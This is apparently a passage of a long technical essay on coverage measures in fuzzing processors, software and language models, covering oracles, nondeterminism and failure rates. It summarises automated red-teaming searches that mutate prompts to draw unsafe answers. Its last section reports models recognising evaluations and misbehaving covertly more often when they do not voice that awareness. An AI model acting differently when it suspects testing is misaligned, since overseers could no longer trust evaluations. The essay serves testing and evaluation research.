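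Fuzzilicon's users don't have to guess which property of an input matters, as long as that property changes the path through the microcode. By contrast, a second test in the same cell of the council's grid adds no coverage, however the chatbot responds.

Even a grid with the right attributes gives a weak guarantee until every cell is safe. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) examined models that score the steps of a written solution. They searched for edits that made a right answer wrong but raised its score. They distinguish cells the search visited, cells where it found such an edit, and cells where a repair comes with a valid limit on the remaining severity.

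The share of repaired cells limits how many cells can still exceed the severity threshold, but it provably can't limit the severity of the worst cell, which may be the only one left unrepaired. On an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, repairing 96% of the cells left a failure 62% as severe as the worst original failure.

To limit the worst case, a tester also needs to know how close every possible edit is to a tested one. Shihab and Afrin show that

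worst remaining severity ≤ ε + *L* × *r*,

where ε is a limit on the severity of the tested edits, *r* is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest tested one, and *L* is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. They caution that their own grid of 25 cells does not cover the space of written reasoning. The council would need values of *L* and *r* for every question a resident might ask, and a count of cells supplies neither.

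### Searches that fill a grid with failures

Some automated searches use a grid to collect varied failures. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with one prompt stored in each cell. In each round, a language model alters a stored prompt to suit another cell, and the model under test answers it. A language model acting as judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in that cell, and the prompt that drew the less safe answer stays. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers from each of two Llama models.

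The feedback is a judgment of the model's answer, so the search is not rewarded for triggering new activity inside the model. The grid depends even less on the model under test. The method chooses a cell before writing the new prompt and does not check afterwards whether the prompt belongs there, because a classifier might sort it wrongly. A filled cell therefore records the instruction given to the model that altered the prompt.

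*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) instead defines variety by the risk category and style an attack actually has. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts per cell, so a cell can hold several different failures. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaces named categories with two scales, which measure how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims. Each scale has 25 steps, giving 625 cells. Judge models score the answers from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5.

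| Model | Cells filled | Cells failing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 |

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failures, so the share of cells filled measures how widely the search ranged rather than how safe the model is. The failure count also depends on the cutoff. GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at 0.50, so a slightly lower cutoff would have counted many of its cells as failures.

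Sorokin and colleagues' search uses a judge's numerical score to decide which combinations of attributes to vary next, and does not try to fill a grid. The score can show that an answer was nearly unsafe, much as branch coverage shows a near miss in the "HI!" program. It gives no guidance if the model comes close to failing internally but its answer looks normal.

### Output classes and confidence

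Output measures suit classifiers best, since classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) proposes measuring how evenly the tests are spread over the classes, how many fall near a boundary between classes, and whether every pair of classes has such borderline tests. Guo and colleagues explain that low confidence identifies the borderline inputs. An email filter with five folders has ten pairs of folders, so a tester who used only clear-cut messages could cover all five classes without testing any of the ten boundaries.

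The tester has to choose how low the confidence must be, as with the threshold in neuron coverage. This measure also tends to miss inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because they appear to lie far from any boundary.

A language model has no fixed list of answers, so the tester must sort its replies into groups such as full answers, partial answers, refusals and requests for clarification. Ma and colleagues suggest using entropy to measure the variety. If *pᵢ* is the share of replies in group *i*, then

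entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

If 100 replies are divided evenly among the four groups, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97 are in one group and the other three have one each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, although both sets of replies reach all four groups. More variety does not always mean better testing or a better model, since a model that should refuse 100 dangerous requests should show very little variety in its replies to them.

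### Tools called and paths taken

An outside tester can count more things when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in steps and uses tools. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five coverage measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

- *Tool coverage* is the share of the available tools that the agent called.
- *Path coverage* is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls observed, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
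- *State coverage* is 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of different simplified states observed and λ is the number expected for that type of agent.
- *Boundary coverage* is the share of extreme values, such as empty lists or maximum lengths, that the agent passed to its tools.
- *Model coverage* is the share of the language models the agent is meant to support that the tests included.

Overall coverage is their geometric mean:

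*C* = (*C*_tool × *C*_path × *C*_state × *C*_boundary × *C*_model)^(1/5).

An agent that scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 1 on the five measures has an overall coverage of 0.63, the geometric mean of those scores. If its developer then decides that it should support four models instead of one, the same tests give a model coverage of 0.25 instead of 1, and overall coverage falls to 0.47. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so that high scores on some measures could not hide a serious gap in another.

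Tool coverage is the closest of these proxies to microcode coverage. The list of tools comes from the agent's design, each tool has a known purpose, and the agent's behaviour determines whether a test reaches it. But the list is short, and one trivial call is enough to cover a tool. A refund of €5 and a refund of €5,000 would count as covering the same tool, even if the model had reasoned soundly about one and carelessly about the other.

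Paths distinguish more kinds of behaviour, but nobody knows how many there are. Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species from a sample:

estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂),

where *d* is the number of different paths observed, *f*₁ the number that appeared exactly once and *f*₂ the number that appeared exactly twice. Suppose the tests produced 20 paths, of which 6 appeared once and 4 appeared twice. The estimated total is 24.5 and coverage is 82%. If the next test produces a new path, there are 21 paths and 7 that appeared once. The estimate rises to 27.1 and coverage falls to 77%, although the test found something new. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall temporarily in this way.

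Because agents behave partly at random, a tester can also find new paths by rerunning the same input. This helps the tester learn what the agent might do, but it also means that a new path may not result from a change to the input. Fuzzilicon avoids this ambiguity by keeping its tests repeatable.

### Categories that matter to users

One reply to these limitations is that users may have little reason to care about internal coverage, because they care whether the system works in the situations they face. Categories based on those situations may be more useful to them than a list of units or addresses.

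*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with software that a language model writes from instructions. The instructions ask for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. The paper's example of a faulty program leaves out the second requirement. Two ordinary tests run every line of this program, so code coverage is already 100% and the test that exposes the fault cannot raise it. The paper therefore counts how many of the requirements in the instructions the tests address. In the same way, tests could cover every entry on an internal list for the council's chatbot without including a question about eviction.

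This argument is strongest when somebody has written down what the system must do. The averaging function has three stated requirements, but the council has no complete list of what residents might ask or how they might ask it. An internal measure might have separated the Polish questions from the English ones, but it would also have separated many inputs that differed in ways unrelated to the wrong deadline. The council could have found the missing attribute more directly by checking which languages its residents use.

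## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage-guided fuzzing is useful only if reaching new items helps to find faults, which is the third of the five premises. Testers use coverage for three purposes that rely on this premise, and each purpose needs different evidence.

- *Steering a search.* Feedback helps if inputs that reach new items lead to faults sooner than other inputs would. A tester can check by running the same fuzzer with and without the feedback and counting the faults.
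- *Comparing test sets or tools.* A tester prefers the one with higher coverage. This makes sense if it usually finds more faults as well.
- *Certifying that testing is sufficient.* A tester stops when coverage reaches a chosen figure. This is safe only if few serious faults remain at that point.

Coverage could guide the early stages of a search well but still be a poor indicator of the faults that remain once coverage stops rising.

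### Fuzzers for ordinary software

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 open-source programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, using about 13 years of processor time in total. Their oracle was a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program to catch errors such as misuse of memory. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers then removed the remaining duplicates, leaving 235.

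Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together during the runs. Their rank correlation averaged 0.91 across the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs, where 1 would mean they always rose in step. But both coverage and the bug count were running totals, which can't fall, so a high correlation was likely whether or not the extra coverage helped to find the bugs.

A harder test is whether the fuzzer with the highest coverage also finds the most bugs. The team ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by branch coverage and once by bugs found, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

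agreement = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1. Suppose four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by bugs. Every *d* is 1 or −1, so the agreement is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6, even though the two rankings have different winners.

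The agreement between coverage and bugs found was only 0.50 in the experiment. Böhme and colleagues also looked at pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures. On about 11% of programs, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs.

Some of this disagreement may come from the bug counts. In 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues tested how consistently each measure ranks fuzzers (*In Bugs We Trust?*). They reused most of the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and ran a similar experiment on Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs. They repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

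| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Fuzzers' coverage on one half of the FuzzBench benchmarks predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug counts on the first half did. Bugs are rare, so finding one or two more can move a fuzzer several places in the ranking. When Madadi and colleagues compared bug rankings from single benchmarks instead of halves, the agreement between two rankings was only 0.07. Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to compare fuzzers of this kind, especially when they have found few bugs.

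These experiments provide less evidence about using coverage to steer a fuzzer, because nearly all the fuzzers used coverage feedback and neither team ran the same fuzzer with and without it. Böhme and colleagues still defend using coverage to guide the search, because bugs are too rare to guide it.

### Reaching code without exposing its faults

A test can run faulty code without triggering the fault. *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (Borgolte, 2026) gives the example of a program that copies its input, one character at a time, into a space meant for ten characters. Inputs of nine and eleven characters take the same branches, but only the longer one overwrites memory outside the space. AFL's counts would not distinguish them either, because AFL puts nine and eleven repetitions in the same range.

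Other faults appear only after earlier parts of an input have put the program into a particular state. Borgolte compares branch coverage to a record of which rooms in a building someone has entered, but not of what they carried in or out. If an input creates an unusual state without taking a new branch, the fuzzer discards it, even if altering it further would have exposed a fault.

StorFuzz, a fuzzer from Borgolte's research group, therefore also keeps inputs that cause the program to store new kinds of values in memory. It found 50 new bugs in seven projects that Google's fuzzing service was already testing, including one in the VLC media player that dated from 2011. Borgolte does not report how many bugs an ordinary fuzzer would have found in those projects in the same extra time. But Google's service had fuzzed VLC for more than four years without finding that bug, which suggests that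 branch coverage was missing useful information.

Borgolte also warns that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Fuzzer designers now compete largely on code coverage, so a new fuzzer may raise coverage in parts of a program that contain few interesting bugs. This could weaken the agreement that Madadi and colleagues found.

### Processor fuzzers with and without feedback

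Researchers have tested steering more directly on processor designs. Processor fuzzers are hard to compare by the bugs they find, because teams test different designs and the easiest bugs are found and fixed first. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted their own bugs. To make these realistic, they surveyed 177 bugs in open-source processors that use RISC-V, an openly available instruction set, and found that all fit two patterns.

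One pattern is a signal mix-up, in which a designer connects the wrong signal. In the Ibex processor, for example, a designer used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one, which allowed unauthorised access to debugging registers. The other pattern is a broken conditional, which mishandles or omits a case. The team's tool introduces both kinds of fault into a processor's RTL. A formal proof then confirms that each change can affect results visible to software.

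The team inserted bugs into three open RISC-V processors and tested three fuzzers on them. Two of the fuzzers, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, generate test programs in the same way but measure coverage differently. Both found the same 41.67% of the inserted bugs, and both found those same bugs again when the team switched off the coverage feedback. The third fuzzer, Cascade, uses no coverage feedback. It found 40% of the bugs and was significantly faster.

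The trials with and without feedback are the stronger evidence, because they change only the feedback. Cascade also generates its test programs differently, so its speed may have little to do with the lack of feedback. Three of the four researchers had also developed Cascade. In *Cascade*, Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi (2024) reported that it reached the same coverage as two other fuzzers, 28.2 times faster than one and 97 times faster than the other, DifuzzRTL. A fuzzer can thus achieve high coverage without using coverage to choose its inputs. Despite being slower, DifuzzRTL found about the same share of the inserted bugs as Cascade.

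The feedback may have made no difference for several reasons. According to *Encarsia*'s project page, the fuzzers did not systematically test the whole instruction set, and their filters for known bugs excluded inputs that might have revealed new ones. Even perfect feedback will not help find a bug if the generator never produces the instruction that triggers it. The inserted bugs may also have included some that almost any test would find and others that these fuzzers could not reach, leaving few on which feedback could have made a difference.

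The researchers suggest another explanation but did not test it. Many parts of a processor work at the same time, so almost any program may put some of them into a new combination of states and raise coverage. The fuzzer would then keep nearly every input, and coverage would barely guide its search. Dense neural networks have a similar problem if the coverage measure records small differences in activations.

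Microcode coverage may be less vulnerable to this problem. Most microcode routines remain unused during a short test, so reaching a new address is a more selective signal. The experiment does not establish whether this is true, because it used open designs and other coverage measures. Fuzzilicon's own trials do not either, since they compared the coverage reached with and without feedback but not the number of faults found.

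Some results from open processors are more favourable to feedback. *GenHuzz* describes a fuzzer that uses a language model to write RISC-V instructions and trains the model with feedback from the hardware. On three processor cores, the fuzzer reached higher coverage than earlier fuzzers and found all the known bugs with fewer tests. However, much of the improvement may come from the language model rather than the feedback.

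The Encarsia project page also overstates the case against coverage by citing software research as evidence that coverage does not correlate with finding bugs. Böhme and colleagues found a strong correlation, although the running totals make it less impressive than it looks. The Encarsia researchers also make a narrower claim on the page, that current measures of hardware structure are inadequate, which fits their results better.

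### Early doubts about neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, and Ren and colleagues cite six studies from 2019 to 2024 that criticize it. In one of them, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attack methods to also increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural, and a stronger bias towards particular predictions.

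This was a more serious objection than a weak correlation, because it meant that trying to raise coverage could make a test set worse. A search can activate unused units by producing strange images that no user would submit, which raises the coverage score without revealing much about how the network behaves in ordinary use. The early studies mainly examined image classifiers, so they left open whether the same problem affects language models.

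### Errors and noise in language models

Ren and colleagues tested whether seven coverage measures respond to errors in language models. For each of the 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly, they made a noise version, with a small change that left the answer correct, and an error version, with a similar change that made the answer wrong.

In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" did not affect its answer (noise), but changing one letter in "medicine" did (an error). If coverage responds to faults, adding errors to the original inputs should raise it more than adding noise.

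On average, the errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noise did. Ren and colleagues put the difference at 0.32 in one place and 0.28 in another, while the values in their table average 0.23. Some differences were larger. In models with the same general design as Llama-2, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the errors and 1.9 with the noise. But the measure that counts outputs above their previous maximum rose by 22.6 points with the errors and 21.8 with the noise. Most of the increase thus came from adding new inputs, whether or not the model answered them correctly.

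### Steering a search with neuron coverage

Ren and colleagues also used three of the measures to guide a fuzzer. They started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Each search produced 10,000 new inputs.

| Measures used to guide the search | Inputs that caused a wrong answer | Gain over unguided search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
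| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Outputs beyond either end of the training range | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Outputs above the training range | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the results support the 4.56% in the abstract, which is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the search with all three measures found 29% more inputs that caused wrong answers. Guidance also helped on translation and summarisation, where a standard score of how closely a model's text matches a reference fell by 7.11% in the unguided search and by 10.65% in the search with all three measures.

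However, the comparison may overstate how much coverage helps. The guided fuzzer kept inputs that raised coverage and altered them again, so its later inputs could contain several changes. The unguided version appears to have altered only the original texts. More changes raise the chance of a wrong answer, but also the chance that the meaning has changed and the expected answer no longer applies.

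This could also explain why neuron coverage helped so little. It was already close to its maximum on some models, so few new inputs could raise it, and the fuzzer would have kept fewer inputs to modify further. A fairer control would choose at random which inputs to keep, much as Fuzzilicon's control replaced the real feedback with random values.

Measuring all three kinds of coverage also took time, about 265 seconds on the classification tasks. The unguided search would need about 2,870 more inputs to find another 456 wrong answers at its success rate. If it could produce and test 11 inputs per second, it would make up the difference in the same 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues do not report its speed.

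They also count every wrong answer as a separate success, though hundreds of altered texts might expose the same weakness, such as a tendency to misread one common word. The software researchers reduced 341,595 reports to 235 bugs, but nobody applied a comparable procedure here. The experiment therefore shows that guidance produced more failing inputs, but not whether it found more kinds of failure.

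The models were also small by current standards. The main ones had between 110 million and 7 billion weights, and the newest dated from 2023. Coverage results were similar across that range, but most of the texts were short, and no task involved long conversations or tools.

### What coverage reveals about variety

The coverage measures did much better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small selection of them, one the same size as the original set and one larger. A measure succeeded if it scored the original set highest and the smaller repetitive set lowest.

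The measures put the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. Each case combines a measure, its setting and a model. Random ordering would succeed in about 5 or 6 of the 33. On translation and summarisation, the measures succeeded in 18 of 22 cases.

A second experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance between categories, such as positive and negative reviews. It compared 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage increased in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases. Part of this result is unsurprising because most of the measures can't fall when a tester adds inputs to an existing set. The comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative, and the mixed set usually scored higher.

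If neuron coverage mainly reflects the variety of the inputs, a tester without access to a model's internals may be missing less than it seems, because they can measure that variety directly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this idea on four image datasets and five networks, using a measure of variety called geometric diversity. Test sets with greater geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults, and the relationship was stronger than for the neuron coverage measures they tried. They estimated the number of faults by grouping similar misclassified images, so that repeated examples of one problem did not inflate the count.

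That result supports using variety to compare sets of ordinary images, but it may not extend to language models. The altered letter in "medicine" changed a model's answer, yet a typical embedding would probably place the two versions close together, so a tester who chose only widely separated inputs would be unlikely to include both. Variety helps a tester sample different kinds of request, but finding faults of this sort requires trying many small changes to the same request.

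### Coverage as a stopping rule

None of these experiments supports using a coverage figure to certify that testing is sufficient. In the software runs, the fuzzers reached most of their eventual coverage in the first 15 minutes but kept finding bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues also cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs were found while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

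A neural network can reach full coverage even sooner. BERT's neuron coverage at the lowest threshold was already 100% on inputs it had answered correctly. Ren and colleagues then made small changes to those inputs and produced thousands of wrong answers. A tester who required only 100% coverage at that threshold would have approved the model before finding any errors.

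## Recognising a fault and reproducing it

A tester has to recognise a fault and usually wants to reproduce it, whatever guides the search. Both are easy with the "HI!" program, which crashes every time it receives the right three bytes. They are harder with a processor, and harder still with a language model.

### When a crash is correct

A processor should stop a program that divides by zero or reads memory it is not allowed to read, and a chip that lets the program continue is faulty. Random instructions do these things constantly, so, as Ormandy points out, a crash may be the correct result.

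Hardware fuzzers typically recognise a fault by comparing the processor with a reference model, a simpler software version of it. According to *SoK*, the model accurately tracks everything a programmer can see, such as the registers. The fuzzer runs the same instructions on both and reports any difference, though a bug in the reference model may be the cause. Reference models also don't reproduce speculation or microcode, where many of the flaws in finished chips lie.

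A tester can instead run the same program on two different chips. Lenzen and colleagues note that two designs may legitimately give different results, which causes false alarms, and that two chips with the same flaw will give the same wrong result. A third method, called Reversi, follows each random instruction with its inverse, such as a subtraction after an addition, so the chip should return to its starting state. Many x86 instructions have no simple inverse, which makes these tests complicated to generate.

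### A program and its fenced twin

Ormandy's fuzzer compares the chip with itself, a method he calls oracle serialization. It generates a random program, then makes a second version with fences between the instructions. A fence makes the processor finish earlier work before it continues, which suppresses speculation and reordering. The two versions may run at very different speeds, but they should end in the same state.

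Suppose register A starts at 6 and register B at 2.

| Original program | Fenced twin | Correct state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| add B to A | add B to A, then wait | A = 8, B = 2 |
| if A is zero, skip the next line | the same, then wait | A = 8, B = 2 |
| double B | double B, then wait | A = 8, B = 4 |
| subtract B from A | subtract B from A | A = 4, B = 4 |

When the processor reaches the second line of the original, it may guess that A is zero. It then skips the doubling and subtracts 2 instead of 4, which gives A = 6. Once it finds that A is 8, it has to discard that result, go back and double B. The twin prevents the processor from running ahead. If the original ends with A = 6 and the twin with A = 4, the processor has failed to undo its wrong guess. The tester only needs to know that the two results should match, not that 4 is the right answer. A mismatch like this led Ormandy to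 Zenbleed, a bug in which AMD processors recovered incorrectly from a wrong guess.

The comparison produces false alarms when the fences change what the program does. Lenzen and colleagues had to deal with several causes in Fuzzilicon.

- Fences move the instructions after them, so an instruction that refers to "the data 20 bytes ahead" now points to the wrong place. Their tool recalculates these distances.
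- A program made of random bytes may jump into the middle of an instruction and run the remaining bytes as a different one. The tool unrolls such stretches into separate instructions before adding fences.
- A program may rewrite its own instructions as it runs. The hypervisor blocks this.

When the results still differ, the fuzzer replays the test one instruction at a time to find where they diverged. Lenzen and colleagues publish no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many reports a person would have to examine for each real flaw.

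The oracle also misses some faults. A chip that always multiplied two particular numbers wrongly would give the same wrong answer with and without fences. Because Fuzzilicon compares registers, it would also miss speculative work that left traces only in the cache.

### Paraphrases that should not change the answer

The fenced twin is an example of metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs when the correct output is unknown. If *f* is the system under test, a metamorphic relation has the form

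if *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) holds, then *S*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) should hold.

For the chip, *R* means "the same program with fences added" and *S* means "the same final state". For a language model, *R* might mean "a paraphrase of the same question" and *S* "the same answer".

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Across 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. In one case, GPT-4 classified a text as leaving open whether a man was performing, but classified a paraphrase of the text as implying that he was.

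The team checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults, so 38% were false alarms. They took equal numbers from each combination of relation, task and model, so the 62% is an average over kinds of test. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later paper on the same tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One relation introduces a spelling mistake that should not matter, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. In processor fuzzing, the instruction set defines what a fence does, and Lenzen and colleagues could correct a wrong address by calculation. No specification defines what a paraphrase must preserve, and a shift in meaning cannot be corrected by a similar calculation.

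Paraphrases also miss many errors, because a model can be consistently wrong. In about 37% of the tests, the model's answer to the original question disagreed with the dataset's label, and the relation flagged only about a quarter of those. It also flagged a further 11% of tests in which the original answer was right, and some of these violations exposed real mistakes on the altered question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably break the relations less often, but better models would not make the paraphrases themselves more reliable.

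### Other models, answer keys and judges

Comparing two language models is like comparing two chips, except that no shared specification requires the same output from both models. Their answers may differ and both be acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation of Charles II to Charles I.

Two models may also share an error, and comparing their answers would miss every case in which both gave the same wrong one. Using the dataset labels, Cho and colleagues found GPT-4 wrong in about 26% of tests and Llama in about 36%. Both would be wrong in about 9% of tests if their errors were independent, and in about 26% if GPT-4 erred only where Llama did. The published figures treat each model separately, so they don't show the overlap.

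Checkable tasks offer the closest thing to a reference model. A tester can run a program the model has written, or look up whether an agent issued the right refund. But an answer key can be too narrow. One of Cho and colleagues' tasks was to name the relation between two things mentioned in a text. The dataset often listed several valid answers, and the team picked one at random as the label. The models' answers differed from that label in 87% of tests, compared with 18% when the task was to judge whether a review was positive. The team attributes the unusual results on the relation task to its multiple correct answers, though nobody counted how many of the 87% were acceptable. A check of the final result can also pass an agent that broke a rule while reaching it.

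For open-ended answers, testers often ask another model to judge. Ma and colleagues call this easy to do but warn that the judge's consistency and bias need monitoring. Cho and colleagues' judge was a small language model that scored how similar two answers were. They set its cut-offs to catch 75% of the real violations in a trial sample. It also did not score "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as equivalent, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering.

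Larger judges handle such cases better, but may have other biases. Anthropic tested whether its models gave transcripts higher marks when told that Claude had written them. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4b*, the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about one bias, but a judge without that bias can still grade transcripts incorrectly.

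When faults are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are faulty, and that a judge catches 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 faulty answers and 495 good ones, so only about 15% of the answers it flags are faulty. A fuzzer that uses the judge's score as feedback makes this worse, because it will keep and alter inputs that produce false flags along with those that reveal real faults.

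### Why the same request gets different answers

Fuzzilicon's hypervisor starts every run with the same registers and memory, but the chip can still behave differently from one run to the next. When Lenzen and colleagues tested speculative micro-operations, they had to distinguish those that always froze the processor from those that only sometimes did. They could, however, repeat a test under the same starting conditions as often as they liked.

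A hosted language model's output normally varies by design, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time.

In practice, a model's output often isn't reproducible, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

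The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change that order. The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, since a seed controls only the choice of tokens.

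Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model. Outside testers can use this method only if the provider offers it.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation from rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A tester looking for the point at which a model starts to fail will probably be working in that middle range. Long reasoning adds to the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how a small difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

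Cho and colleagues measured how this variation affects test results. They reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. The model failed at least six of the ten runs in 62% of the tests, but all ten in only 28%. Repetition also didn't distinguish real faults from false alarms. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run. A false alarm can recur because a badly made paraphrase is still bad when the test is rerun.

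### A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs

When behaviour varies, a fault is a rate, and the tester has to decide how many runs are enough to see it. If a failure has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, then

chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, *p* is 0.001. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.999ⁿ must be 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 runs.

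| Runs | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

The tester needs about 4,700 runs of one input to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault twice, and so of reproducing it. Giving 3,000 runs to each of 1,000 inputs would take 3 million runs.

On the Intel chip, 3,000 runs would take under two seconds at Fuzzilicon's overhead of 571 microseconds per run. Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run of an agent built on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000.

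Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 80% of the time. If it succeeds in nine of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is 60% to 98%, so the agent could be well below the requirement and the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the interval is 83% to 94%, so the agent passes. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. In his experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Such methods work well for common failures, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would barely change the success rate.

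### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Microcode counters can disturb a chip, but the chip does not recognise that it is being tested. A language model may recognise this from its input, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Leading models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic said it had withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios. The model had clearly recognised all three as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, METR observed substantial reasoning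 about the evaluation environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and adds that the model doesn't always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that, across 15 open models, the activations of larger models separated tests from real use more clearly.

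It is less certain how far recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers can investigate this by editing the model's written reasoning. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing remarks about being tested made covert misbehaviour more frequent, and adding them made it less frequent. The model still sometimes misbehaved when it thought it was being tested, and the speaker did not fully know why.

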